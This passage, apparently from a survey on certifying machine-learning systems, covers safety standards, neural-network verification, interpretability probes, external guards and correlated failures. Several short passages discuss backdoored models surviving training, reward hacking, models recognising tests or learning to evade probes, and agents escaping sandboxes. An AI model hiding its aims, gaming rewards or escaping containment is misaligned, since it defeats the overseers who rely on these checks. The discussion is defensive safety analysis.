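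Salay and Czarnecki propose an extra testing requirement that ordinary software seldom needs. Developers would have to analyse why each test passed or failed, because passing for the wrong reason is a form of unintended function. They would also have to show that every feature the model uses has a causal connection with the answer. The average brightness of a picture might correlate with the presence of pedestrians in a particular data set, but a car should not brake because of it. Both proposals depend on tools that can explain a network's answers correctly, so the lack of readability is also a problem here.

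### Modules, and what happens when they change

Integrity levels apply to individual functions, so engineers can concentrate on the parts with a high level, provided those parts have clear boundaries. ISO 26262 restricts the size of components and requires the contents of each to be closely related, so that assessors can understand the system piece by piece.

Salay and Czarnecki illustrate the benefit with an object detector that draws a box around each object and labels it. If only the position matters for safety, the developers can treat the labelling less strictly. This works well when separate programs do the two jobs, but if one network does both, the jobs usually share weights, so careless labelling could affect the boxes.

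The extreme case is an end-to-end system, such as a network that steers a car directly from raw sensor data, without separate parts for finding the lane or planning a path. Salay and colleagues argue that such a system has no units in the standard's sense. Researchers may be able to find regions of the network that seem to do separate jobs, but this structure emerged during training, and retraining on slightly different data can change it arbitrarily. An end-to-end system may also need exponentially more training data than one with a programmed architecture. Salay and colleagues therefore recommend that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end uses of machine learning.

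For networks inside a conventional architecture, TR 5469 adapts the rules on module size by counting nodes, connections or layers instead of lines of code. These are easy to count, but a limit on lines of code is useful because a person can read a short program. Even a network far too small for most vision tasks would be too large to read in that way.

IEC 61508-3, the software part of IEC 61508, lists methods for handling modifications. Engineers analyse the impact of the change, check the changed module and those it affects, and validate the whole system again if necessary. TR 5469 considers all of these methods applicable to AI. They do apply, but they can take more work for a neural network. In an ordinary program, impact analysis can show that a change to the wiper code leaves the brakes untouched. Retraining can alter every weight in a network, so engineers have to treat the whole network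 as the changed module and check all of it again.

Even retraining on identical data may produce a different network. Salay and colleagues explain that training can end at any of several solutions, which may behave similarly but have very different internal structures. An assessor who has studied the inside of one version can't assume the conclusions hold for the next. Tests of behaviour are easier to repeat. If a developer retrains every week and wants to support the SIL 4 ceiling for a function that acts on demand, with 95% confidence each time, the tests must include 30,000 new demands without a failure each week, or about 1.6 million a year. A test bench might manage this if the developer has an oracle and a supply of fresh cases.

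Engineers can credit a program's past operation as evidence of its safety only if the program has not changed and its future inputs will have the same distribution as its past ones. Developers often retrain a learned system because its inputs have drifted, in which case neither condition holds. TR 5469 describes extending to AI the statistical assumptions used for random hardware failures and for software "proven in use" as a relatively novel approach.

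If a system continues to learn in service, its behaviour gradually moves away from what the engineers tested. TR 5469 recommends that, during development, they list the events that could require a change and agree on a protocol for making it. This helps with scheduled retraining, but less so when the system changes itself between inspections.

### Hazards when nothing has broken

ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. Salay and colleagues argued in 2017 that this definition was too narrow. If a car steers itself well most of the time, the driver may stop watching the road and may lose the skill to take over. The steering system has not malfunctioned, and the driver has not obviously misused it. They recommended that the standard cover harm from such interactions between people and vehicles.

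TR 5469 describes the opposite mistake, in which a human supervisor overrides a system that is behaving correctly. An automated car drives slowly because it has detected black ice. The person behind the wheel, unaware of the ice, sees no reason for the low speed and takes control. This increases the risk that the supervisor was there to reduce.

ISO 21448 covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Salay and Czarnecki describe its scope as foreseeable misuse and unsafe behaviour that occurs without a malfunction, especially because of the limits of sensors and algorithms. The one-second braking delay in Uber's self-driving software is a clear example, since a search for broken components would not have found it. A vision network that misreads a rare scene is another, since its weights produce the error without any malfunction.

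ISO 21448 was still in development when Salay and Czarnecki wrote. The draft covered performance limits in the hazard analysis and in tests of the whole vehicle, but set no requirements for software development. The 2022 edition has an annex on what the standard implies for machine learning. The standard's approach gives engineers a reason to look for dangerous scenes rather than broken parts. That is the right search for a learned system, but engineers still have to think of the scenes or encounter them.

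### Sorting AI by class and use

According to TR 5469, mature functional safety standards do not cover the use of AI, and some explicitly forbid it. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3 does have an entry for one narrow use, "artificial intelligence – fault correction", in its list of methods for designing software architecture. TR 5469 goes through that list method by method, but for this entry it notes only that the entry is under review for future editions. It gives the same note for dynamic reconfiguration, where it discusses robots that adjust their weights through individual learning.

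A rule covering all "AI" would be too broad in any case. Ladkin points out that engineers can mostly use standard methods to verify older, symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. A hand-written logic program may count as AI and still be easier to check than a large program that doesn't. Whether the behaviour came from training is what matters for finding hidden faults.

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough. For Class III, engineers cannot identify such methods. A single product can contain more than one class. The code libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

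The report combines the class with a usage level, which depends on what the AI does in the system.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, able to make decisions automatically | A network that can stop a warehouse robot |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, unable to make decisions automatically | A diagnostic tool inside the system |
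| B1 | Used only in development, where the resulting function can make decisions automatically | An offline design tool |
| B2 | Used only in development, where the resulting function cannot make decisions automatically | An offline design tool |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A controller that changes how often the safety system has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough to have no effect on it | Software isolated in a sandbox |

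At level D, engineers can apply the existing standards to any class of technology because the system's safety does not depend on the AI. At every other level, Class I technology falls under the existing standards and Class II needs additional requirements. For Class III, the report found no suitable set of methods at the time of publication.

The difficult decision is whether a given network belongs in Class II or Class III, and the report's two examples understate the difficulty. The warehouse robot and a car with a deep network that interprets camera images are both at level A1, and the report puts both in Class II because it can name methods for each desirable property. To specify a pedestrian's appearance, it names manual curation of the data and active learning, in which the developers select the examples that will be most useful for training. Two people label each image independently,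 and a third labels a random 10%. These methods are good for controlling data quality, but they do not produce the missing rule for what counts as a pedestrian. Neither example sets a tolerated failure rate or assigns a SIL, so a reader cannot tell whether the methods would reduce the risk enough.

An annex to the report marks most of the methods in IEC 61508-3 as applicable to AI, but it covers only Class I elements, which by definition fit the existing standards. It therefore does not show that most of the standard transfers to AI in general. Its notes also give much weaker support for applying the methods to trained models. Coding standards, for example, work for the libraries but are "very difficult" to apply to the models, and formal proof is hardly possible for a whole application.

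### Ladkin's objection

Ladkin criticises the technical report for assuming an architecture that does not fit some of the earliest safety-critical uses of neural networks. In July 1989, an airliner lost all its aerodynamic controls, and the crew steered it with the engines alone. NASA afterwards adapted an MD-11 airliner so that pilots could steer with the engines using their ordinary controls. A neural network translated their commands into different amounts of thrust from the engines. The developers trained the network before the flight, and it continued to adapt in the air, which engineers call adaptive control.

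The text that Ladkin quotes describes AI as a model, which holds the knowledge, and an algorithm, which queries the model to make something like a prediction. It compares the algorithm to a software library and gives it no safety role of its own. Ladkin replies that a controller does not fit this description because it contains a neural network itself and sends commands to the engines, and a wrong command can cause harm directly. He concludes that the report does not adequately address the safety of adaptive control.

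Ladkin's quotations differ from the published text and seem to come from a draft. The published version divides AI into a model and its parameters, and says that the parameters often hold the knowledge that matters for safety. An adaptive controller fits this description better, since its knowledge is in the weights. Ladkin's conclusion still holds, but for a different reason: the published table allows learning only during development at every usage level except D, where the AI has no effect on safety. A controller that keeps learning in flight is at level A1 if it belongs to the safety-related system, so the table does not cover it.

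Ladkin would describe a learned component with a few simpler properties. The component's subject is precise if questions about it have definite answers in the real world, and vague to the extent that they do not. Arithmetic is precise, while whether a medical scan looks normal is vague. The component is accurate if its answers agree with the real ones, and traceable if it can justify its answers on request. To assess safety, engineers would find out which questions the rest of the system will put to the component and whether it answers them accurately.

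This account is clearer than the classes and levels, and it directs attention to the inputs that matter, but it does not make the assessment easier. Ladkin requires an adaptive controller to be accurate on every input within its operating range. The trigger set must therefore be empty, which sampling can't establish. For vague subjects, the engineers must also decide whose judgement counts as the real answer.

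TR 5469 is purely informative, so a company cannot violate it. Ladkin warns that it still matters, because courts and other organisations take such documents as evidence of how the profession thinks things should be done. An optimistic classification in an example could therefore influence what people accept in practice.

### Newer documents for cars and aircraft

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) goes further than TR 5469 because it contains requirements for conformity. It applies alongside ISO 26262 and gives AI systems their own safety life cycle. ISO 26262 moves from requirements to design and code, while ISO/PAS 8800 has a separate life cycle for data sets, with safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. In effect, it treats the data set as something engineers build and check, which is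 reasonable when the data replace much of the program.

ISO/PAS 8800 also covers how to derive safety requirements for AI, including thresholds and limits on inadequate outputs, and discusses the roles of numerical targets and qualitative arguments. A clause on operation covers collecting field data, retraining and renewed approval, and provides for developers to re-evaluate the safety argument periodically while the system is in use. An ordinary program's safety case also needs revision when something changes, but a change in the environment alone can make a learned system's safety argument out of date. ISO and IEC are also preparing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, whose Part 3 was at the committee-draft stage in April 2026.

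In aviation, Delseny and colleagues attribute the difficulty of certifying learned systems to two differences from classical software: learning is fundamentally stochastic, and data rather than instructions determine the behaviour. Their group, which included engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault and the French railway operator SNCF, identified seven main challenges, including specifiability, verifiability, data quality and the assessment of failure probabilities.

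Delseny and colleagues think practices for machine learning should emerge as DO-178C did, gradually and by consensus among engineers, regulators and other experts, with data scientists taking part, rather than by simply relaxing that standard. They also limited their analysis to systems that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. This is a sensible starting point for aircraft, but it excludes reinforcement learning, which developers use to train language models as agents, and any system that adapts in flight.

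### What carries over

Hazard analysis transfers almost unchanged, because it starts from the harm. A press can crush a hand whether a program or a network controls it. TR 5469 states that the level of safety a system needs does not depend on whether it contains AI. Engineers can therefore assign a SIL to a safety function before deciding how to build it. If a network cannot meet that SIL, the developer cannot use this as an argument for a lower one.

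Analysing how failures lead to harm also transfers. Salay and colleagues argue that a learned component can fail in only one way, by giving an incorrect output for some input, and that most software failures take the same form. The underlying faults are different. They may be in the training data, the network's layout, the learning algorithm or, in reinforcement learning, the reward. Salay and colleagues imagine a car that loses reward for driving too close to others and learns to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it doesn't detect how close it is. They think existing analysis can handle this case because the behaviour traces back to a fault in the reward function. TR 5469 suggests applying the same kind of analysis to each step of training to find where bias could enter.

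However, "an incorrect output" is a rather coarse description for an agent that takes many steps. Each command may be acceptable alone, but the sequence may cause harm. Analysts can treat the whole sequence as the output, but then they have far more possible failures to consider than for a detector that answers yes or no.

Independent review transfers well. IEC 61508 already sets levels of independence for assessors, and TR 5469 suggests similar independence between the teams that handle training and test data. Separating the teams protects against mistakes that are easy to make and hard for the responsible team to notice, such as putting the same patients' X-rays in both sets. Independent reviewers also have to watch for differences in vocabulary. Machine learning engineers use "validation" for a check during development that training has converged, whereas safety engineers use it for evidence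 that the finished system is safe in its intended use. A project record that calls a network validated may therefore mean much less than an assessor assumes.

A safety case for a learned system can keep the conventional form of argument, but it needs different evidence. In a conventional case, much of the evidence comes from tracing and inspection. When these are missing, the case has to rely more on tests, data quality and protections outside the learned component, and it should state this reliance explicitly.

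### Do the standards reach frontier models?

The worked examples in TR 5469 are a car and a warehouse robot, and Ladkin explicitly excludes language models from his paper. Anyone who wants to use this engineering on a frontier model has to decide how much of it applies.

The case for applying the safety standards to learned systems relies on the parts that do not depend on how the software works. A developer can list the ways a model might cause serious harm, describe the people, tools and controls around it, and have outsiders challenge the safety argument. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found gaps this way without needing to understand the network's weights. A developer that rejects these methods because it considers its models too novel gives up checks that would work.

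The case against transferring the standards starts with how functional safety defines its scope. IEC 61508 deals with a particular piece of equipment, and each safety function responds to a specific hazardous event. A chat assistant has no single piece of equipment, and its users constantly find new uses for it. It is also the kind of end-to-end system that worried Salay and colleagues. One set of weights handles medical questions, programming, poetry and refusals, so engineers cannot assign a strict integrity level to refusals and a lower one to poetry. On this view, a company could complete all the paperwork for a safety case and still have little evidence about the model's behaviour.

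Both arguments are sound, and the usage levels of TR 5469 help show where each applies. A language model that writes code for a machine's safety controller is used only during development. TR 5469 identifies no suitable requirements for a Class III tool in this role, but engineers can apply the same tracing, inspection and coverage checks to its code as to a human programmer's. The model's hidden faults then matter only if they produce errors that those checks miss. If the same model decides in real time whether to stop the machine, engineers have no such code to inspect, and the objections apply in full.

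Companies that run agents inside a sandbox presumably want to claim level D, where the AI has no effect on safety. TR 5469 gives a sandbox as an example of the necessary separation, but the Hugging Face breach showed that such separation can fail. A developer who claims level D has to show that the separation works against the model it contains, even if that model tries to get out.

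## What evidence other than behaviour can show a fault is absent?

Besides testing a sample of a system's behaviour, engineers can prove mathematically that a network has some property, examine its internal activations for signs of a fault, or surround it with ordinary equipment that keeps its mistakes from doing harm. These methods avoid some of the weaknesses of testing but rely on assumptions of their own.

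### Proving a property for every input

A proof can cover every input in a region, including those nobody has tested. *Reluplex* (2017) describes a solver that searches for such proofs, tried mainly on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft which way to turn. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total.

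Each network has 300 neurons and takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Two more quantities, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, determine which of the 45 networks to use. The network scores five possible pieces of advice, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

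These networks are much easier to specify than a pedestrian detector, because their inputs are physical quantities. An engineer can write "if the other aircraft is directly ahead, never advise clear of conflict" and translate it exactly into limits on the five inputs and the five scores. Engineers can also check the networks' outputs against the old table.

The solver tries to prove a property by searching for an input that violates it. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or 0 if it is not. For any given combination of neurons with positive totals, the network reduces to linear equations, and standard methods can determine whether these have a solution within given limits. But 300 neurons have 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90, which is too many to try.

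It avoids most of them by calculating bounds. A small example in the paper has one input x between 0 and 1, two neurons, and the output

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

The solver finds that y can lie between 0.5 and 1, with x = 0.5 as an example. Suppose an engineer instead wants to prove that y never exceeds 1. Since x is never negative, the first neuron always outputs x and the second always outputs 0. So y = x, which completes the proof without trying any combinations. In a larger network, the bounds at first settle which case applies for only some of the neurons. The solver then picks an unsettled neuron, tries both cases, and recalculates the bounds in each. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the neurons this way often settled all the rest.

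The solver checked ten written properties, some on many networks and some on only one.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| Other aircraft directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
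| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted |
| Four other properties about consistent advice | 1 each | Proved |

The solver proved that the property held in 130 of 171 combinations of property and network. The 41 proofs of the first property took about 110 hours of computing.

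The 35 networks that broke the second property strongly tended to repeat their previous advice, which could make "clear of conflict" the worst option even for a distant aircraft. Engineers later judged this acceptable, so the mistake was in the written property. The solver's other refutation confirmed a real disagreement between a network and the original table. Simulations had already shown this disagreement, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining.

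The proofs rule out failures within the regions they cover, which testing could not do. Earlier certification work had run 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if these had been independent, representative and free of failures, the 3/n limit would still allow a failure rate of up to two per million encounters.

But the proof depends on the solver's arithmetic. Exact fractions were too slow, so the researchers used ordinary rounded numbers. They measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps of one kind and recalculated from the original equations if it exceeded one millionth. *Reluplex* states that this made errors less likely but does not guarantee a sound result. Each proof also applies to only one fixed set of weights, so when the developers retrain the network that disagreed with the table, they will have to prove its properties again.

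Above all, a proof covers only the properties someone specified. The ten properties do not include a guarantee that the aircraft will not collide. A network that satisfies all ten can still give fatal advice if a sensor reports the wrong distance.

### Larger networks and smaller regions

For images, engineers usually prove a more limited property called local robustness. A network is locally robust at an image x if it gives the same answer to every image x′ that differs from x by at most δ in each pixel value. Engineers can prove this without defining a pedestrian, but the proof covers only a small box around one image. Proof time can rise steeply with the size of the box. For one point tested on an ACAS Xu network, *Reluplex* reports that a proof took six seconds with δ = 0.01 and four hours with δ = 0.1.

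Researchers now compare solvers at an annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe. ACAS Xu is still one of the benchmarks. The solvers get 116 seconds for each of 186 problems, some of which originally took days. The networks in the benchmarks vary widely in size:

| Network | Size | What the solver must check |
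|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 parameters | Properties over ranges of physical quantities |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 parameters | Two properties over the whole bounded state space, with 2 to 6 dimensions |
| Vision transformers | 2 or 3 layers | Same answer when each colour value changes by up to 1/255 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million parameters | Same answer when between one pixel and the whole image changes |

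These are the sizes of the problems researchers set, and a solver may fail to answer some of them. The competition also allows only six hours per benchmark, so a developer with more time might prove more.

The proposers simplified several networks to make the problems manageable. They gave the vision transformers fewer layers than usual, and these networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. An object detector in the competition works on images of 52 by 52 pixels, and they replaced most of its original network with a much smaller one.

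A proof may cover only a small part of a system. In one chatbot benchmark, the sentences either ask whether the user is talking to a robot or request medical advice. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list. The researchers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew a box around the resulting lists. A solver can prove that the small network classifies everything in the box correctly, but nobody has verified the language model, which determines whether the next user's wording falls inside the box.

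*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) noted that methods for proving robustness worked only with few neurons or few varying inputs. The competition's largest network is far bigger than those of 2017, but it still has only a small fraction of the parameters of a large language model. The paper also pointed out that many desirable properties have no formal specification. The competition's properties are inequalities between numbers, and nobody knows how to write "never gives dangerous medical advice" in that form.

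They concluded that existing methods could not provide a provable guarantee for a whole learned system, and proposed aiming for provable statistical guarantees instead. They also doubted arguments based on the probability that a program is perfect, because failures in learned systems are too easy to find.

The solvers need checking too. The competition awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. One benchmark contains violations that ordinary search methods struggle to find, to catch solvers that wrongly report a proof. Rounding is also still a problem. In 2026 the organisers stopped accepting a near miss as a full refutation, because it let a solver "refute" a property that another solver had correctly proved. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the network they run to check an answer uses rounded arithmetic, while many solvers assume exact arithmetic. A proof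 about the exact network may therefore not hold for the program on the aircraft if the result is very close to a limit.

### Reading the network's internals

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal mechanisms that produce a network's behaviour. If researchers could identify the mechanism behind a hidden fault, they might find the fault without guessing its trigger, just as a reviewer can find a maintenance mode by reading ordinary code.

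One common tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input. To build a probe for dishonesty, for example, researchers collect activations while a model gives honest and dishonest answers, then train the probe to tell them apart. Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then try to work out what each feature represents. Other researchers trace circuits, groups of connected features that together carry out a task.

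In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey research into how models work and ask whether this understanding makes them safer. They report that by mid-2024 sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of parameters. But they think it is unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural methods handle badly. The problems they cover include duplicate features and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. A set of features that depends on the random start is weak evidence that a mechanism is absent from the model.

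The survey also warns against inferring too much from a probe. If a probe can read the length of a sentence from a model's activations, the information is present, but the model may not use it. To show that it does, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of interpretability, which they treat as one method among many.

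Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that probing methods may fail if the dangerous behaviour has no stable internal representation. They also warn that training a model against a probe's readings may teach it to deceive more effectively.

### How many samples does a probe need?

Srivastava, who proved limits on testers who see only outputs, also tried to calculate how much a probe would help. The probe guesses for each input whether the model's hidden fault is active. Its sensitivity is the share of trigger inputs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other inputs that it correctly leaves alone. Srivastava defines the probe's quality as

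γ = sensitivity + specificity − 1

so a perfect probe has γ = 1 and a probe that guesses at random has γ = 0. To estimate the risk in use to within r, with a probability of at most h of being further off, the preprint claims that this many samples are enough:

(18 / (γ²r²)) × ln(12/h)

The tester needs that many inputs from service and the same number from the test distribution. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, so γ = 0.8, and the tester wants an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence. The formula then gives about 1.5 million of each, or about 25 million of each if the probe is right only 60% of the time. The main attraction of the result is that the formula does not depend on how rare the trigger is in tests.

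However, this is partly because the tester with the probe receives inputs from service, which Srivastava's other testers do not. Anyone who has such inputs and can judge the harm from each answer could estimate the risk without a probe. Averaging the harm over about 18,400 inputs would give an estimate to within 0.01 at the same confidence. The probe is more useful if nobody can judge the answers in time.

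The proof also contains a mistake. It weights the average harm among flagged and unflagged inputs by the size of each group, but the formula for the estimate omits those weights. Suppose one input in ten activates the fault, and answers are always harmful for those inputs and never for the rest. The true risk is 0.1, but with the same 90% probe, Srivastava's formulas give about 0.012, however many samples the tester collects. The sample bound therefore still needs a correct proof.

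The part of the method that estimates how often the fault is active does work, if the tester knows how good the probe is. The formula is

share of trigger inputs = (share flagged − (1 − specificity)) / γ

In the example, the probe flags 18% of inputs, and the formula correctly gives (0.18 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.1. Now suppose the probe's sensitivity to this particular fault is only 10%, but the tester still believes it is 90%. The probe then flags 10% of inputs, as many as the tester would expect from false alarms alone, so the formula gives zero. The tester concludes that the fault is never active, although it is active on one input in ten.

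To measure a probe's sensitivity, developers need inputs where they know the fault is active. They can plant faults in a model and count how many the probe catches, but a fault that arose by accident may look different inside the network. Developers who use a language model to judge answers have the same difficulty. Srivastava's analysis also assumes that the fault is either on or off, but a trained model's bad behaviour may vary by degrees.

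### A guard around the learned part

Engineers can sometimes make a system safe without establishing anything about the network inside it. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that developers should treat learned components as untrusted black boxes and check or guard them from outside while they run. They call this the safe use of AI, as opposed to trying to build safe AI.

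A neural network that controls a robot arm's speed could make the arm hit a person at high speed. Engineers can add a light curtain, which detects anyone who comes within reach, and a limiter between the network and the motor. If anything interrupts the curtain's light, the limiter reduces any command above a fixed speed to that speed. The limiter has two inputs and one rule, so engineers can specify it completely, read every line of its program and test every branch.

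The limiter now performs the safety function, so the network's trigger set can be any size without causing this hazard. In the terms of ISO/IEC TR 5469, the network is outside the safety function and affects only how often the limiter has to act. The network's faults remain, but most of the difficult questions about them no longer need to be answered.

The arrangement works only if the limiter has final control of the motor, reacts in time, and gets its information from a source other than the network. It must also be switched on, unlike the Volvo's own emergency braking in the Tempe crash.

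Guards become harder to build as AI performs more of a system's functions. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a range of systems. At one end is a self-driving car with a lot of conventional engineering, whose learned parts need external checks. Even here the guard may need AI, because detecting pedestrians is difficult without it. They suggest that an AI guard should differ from the main system and be demonstrably more reliable. But if the guard is a neural network, engineers have to demonstrate its reliability by the same methods that were inadequate for the first network.

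A learned guard can also do harm itself, as SMIRK's safety cage did when it rejected pedestrians as anomalies.

When a system consists mostly of a language model, developers often try to build protection into the model through further training or instructions in its prompt. Bloomfield and Rushby think this protection will inevitably be imperfect, because a language model has a huge number of defects that are each rare. They conclude that such systems need external checks too. Ordinary software can check the answers to some tasks. For others, a developer can run several copies with slightly different inputs and compare the results, for instance to look for bias.

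Bloomfield and Rushby admit that correctness is hard to specify and check for general agents, which do any work a person does at a computer. A guard can still enforce simple limits, such as a maximum payment or a list of permitted websites, but it can't determine whether a report is misleading. A model may also cause harm while working exactly as its user wants. If a criminal asks for a way into a company's network and the model finds one, the guard has no malfunction to detect.

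The argument for external guards is convincing where harm passes through a narrow point, such as a motor or a bank transfer. It is less convincing for advice, because the harm depends on the content of the words. Bloomfield and Rushby go further and call aligning opaque AI systems an intractable problem that developers should stop trying to solve. Their short position paper does not establish this, and their account of general agents shows why developers can't rely on guards alone.

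### When there is no safe state

The robot arm is easy to protect because slow movement is safe in almost any situation. Many machines have no such safe action. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and no single piece of ACAS Xu advice is always safe. "Clear of conflict" is wrong when another aircraft is directly ahead, and a strong turn may be wrong when the other aircraft is approaching from the side of the turn. A guard for this system would need data on the other aircraft's position and direction, and would have to solve much of the same problem as the network.

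In other cases the guard can prevent one hazard but not its opposite. If a learned controller sets the dose of an insulin pump, a limiter can cap the amount per hour to prevent a large overdose. Too little insulin is also dangerous, but the limiter cannot simply impose a minimum, because that could harm a patient whose blood sugar is already low. Stopping a car suddenly may be safe in a car park but very dangerous on a motorway. Refusing to answer is often safe for a chat assistant, but not if the user is describing the symptoms of a heart attack.

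Engineers can then look for a fallback that is safe for a limited time, such as pulling over to the hard shoulder or handing control to a pilot. These fallbacks need their own specification, because the car has to find the hard shoulder and the pilot has to be ready to take over.

### Does confidence multiply?

Tests, proofs, probes and guards each have gaps, so it seems sensible to use several of them. Suppose a network gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 demands and a guard misses one dangerous command in 1,000. The combined rate is one accident in a million demands only if the guard's miss rate is still one in 1,000 on the demands where the network fails. If fog blinds the network's camera and the guard uses the same camera, the guard may miss nearly all of the dangerous commands, and the accident rate is then close to one in 1,000.

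Software engineers learned this from multi-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system takes a majority vote. Butler and Finelli work through the case of three versions that each fail on one input in a million. The system fails if at least two versions fail together. If the failures are independent, the probability per input is

3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3 × 10^-12

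At one input a second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. Without the assumption of independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs. If two programs with that failure rate failed independently, they would fail together on about one in two million inputs. Coincident failures were much more common than they would be if the versions failed independently, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level. Other researchers confirmed the result.

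Programs written by different people can fail together because some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle correctly. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, and each version fails on a hard input with probability 0.7 and never on other inputs. The average failure rate is 0.07%, as in the experiment. Two versions fail together with probability 0.001 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about one in 2,000, which is 1,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The programmers never spoke to each other, but they worked from the same specification and found the same parts difficult.

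Butler and Finelli add that no feasible experiment can establish independence for very reliable systems, although experiments can disprove it, as Knight and Leveson's did. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they really fail together once in 10 million hours, coincident failures are 1,000 times as common as the calculation suggests, yet a 100-year test would probably reveal none.

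Dung and Mai apply the same reasoning to methods for making AI systems behave as intended. If ten protections each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 10^-10. If they all fail in the same circumstances, that probability is 0.1, the same as for a single protection.

To see which case was closer to the truth, they checked seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a model that learns early in training to hide its aims. Three methods that fit easily into current training, including training on human ratings and on AI ratings, shared almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven methods were vulnerable if a model generalised from its training in a dangerous way. Having models debate in front of a judge was a good complement to detecting and altering concepts in a model's activations.

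Dung and Mai reached these verdicts by argument and call them exploratory. They cite some experimental support for the general worry. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted a trigger in a language model and found that three standard training methods could fail to remove it, even when used together.

A clean probe reading adds little to a clean behavioural test if both methods miss the same faults. An assessor can weigh such evidence as the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did. Suppose each clean result is ten times as likely when a fault is absent as when one is present. An assessor who starts with even odds should be 91% confident that there is no fault after seeing one clean result. Seeing both should raise that to 99% if the methods' errors are independent, but leave it at 91% if the probe misses exactly the faults that the test misses.

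A few problems affect several kinds of evidence at once, while others affect only some.

| Problem | Random tests | Proof | Probe | Limiter on commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the hazard | May find it, if the oracle recognises it | No property covers it | No examples to train on | No limit for it |
| Inputs in use differ from those in tests | The 3/n limit no longer holds | Holds inside its region | Accuracy may change | Works if its own sensors do |
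| The system recognises tests | Results may mislead | Holds | Results may mislead | Works |

Errors in the hazard analysis are therefore the most important common cause of failure. If the analysis leaves out a hazard, adding a proof and a limiter to the tests will probably not help, because engineers used the same list of hazards to write the property being proved and to design the limit. A second team's hazard analysis may add more confidence than another round of tests, although separate teams can make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson found with programmers.

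A proof or a limiter can compensate for a poor sample of test inputs, because neither depends on how often an input occurs. A limiter also acts on the network's command, so whatever caused the network to misinterpret the image need not affect the limiter.

Engineers can partly measure the dependence between a network and its guard by testing the guard on inputs where the network has already failed. By the 3/n rule, if the guard catches all of about 30 independent failures, they can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in ten such failures. This is practical for a network that fails often enough to supply the cases, but a developer whose network has never failed in a test would have to create failures artificially and hope that the real ones resemble them.
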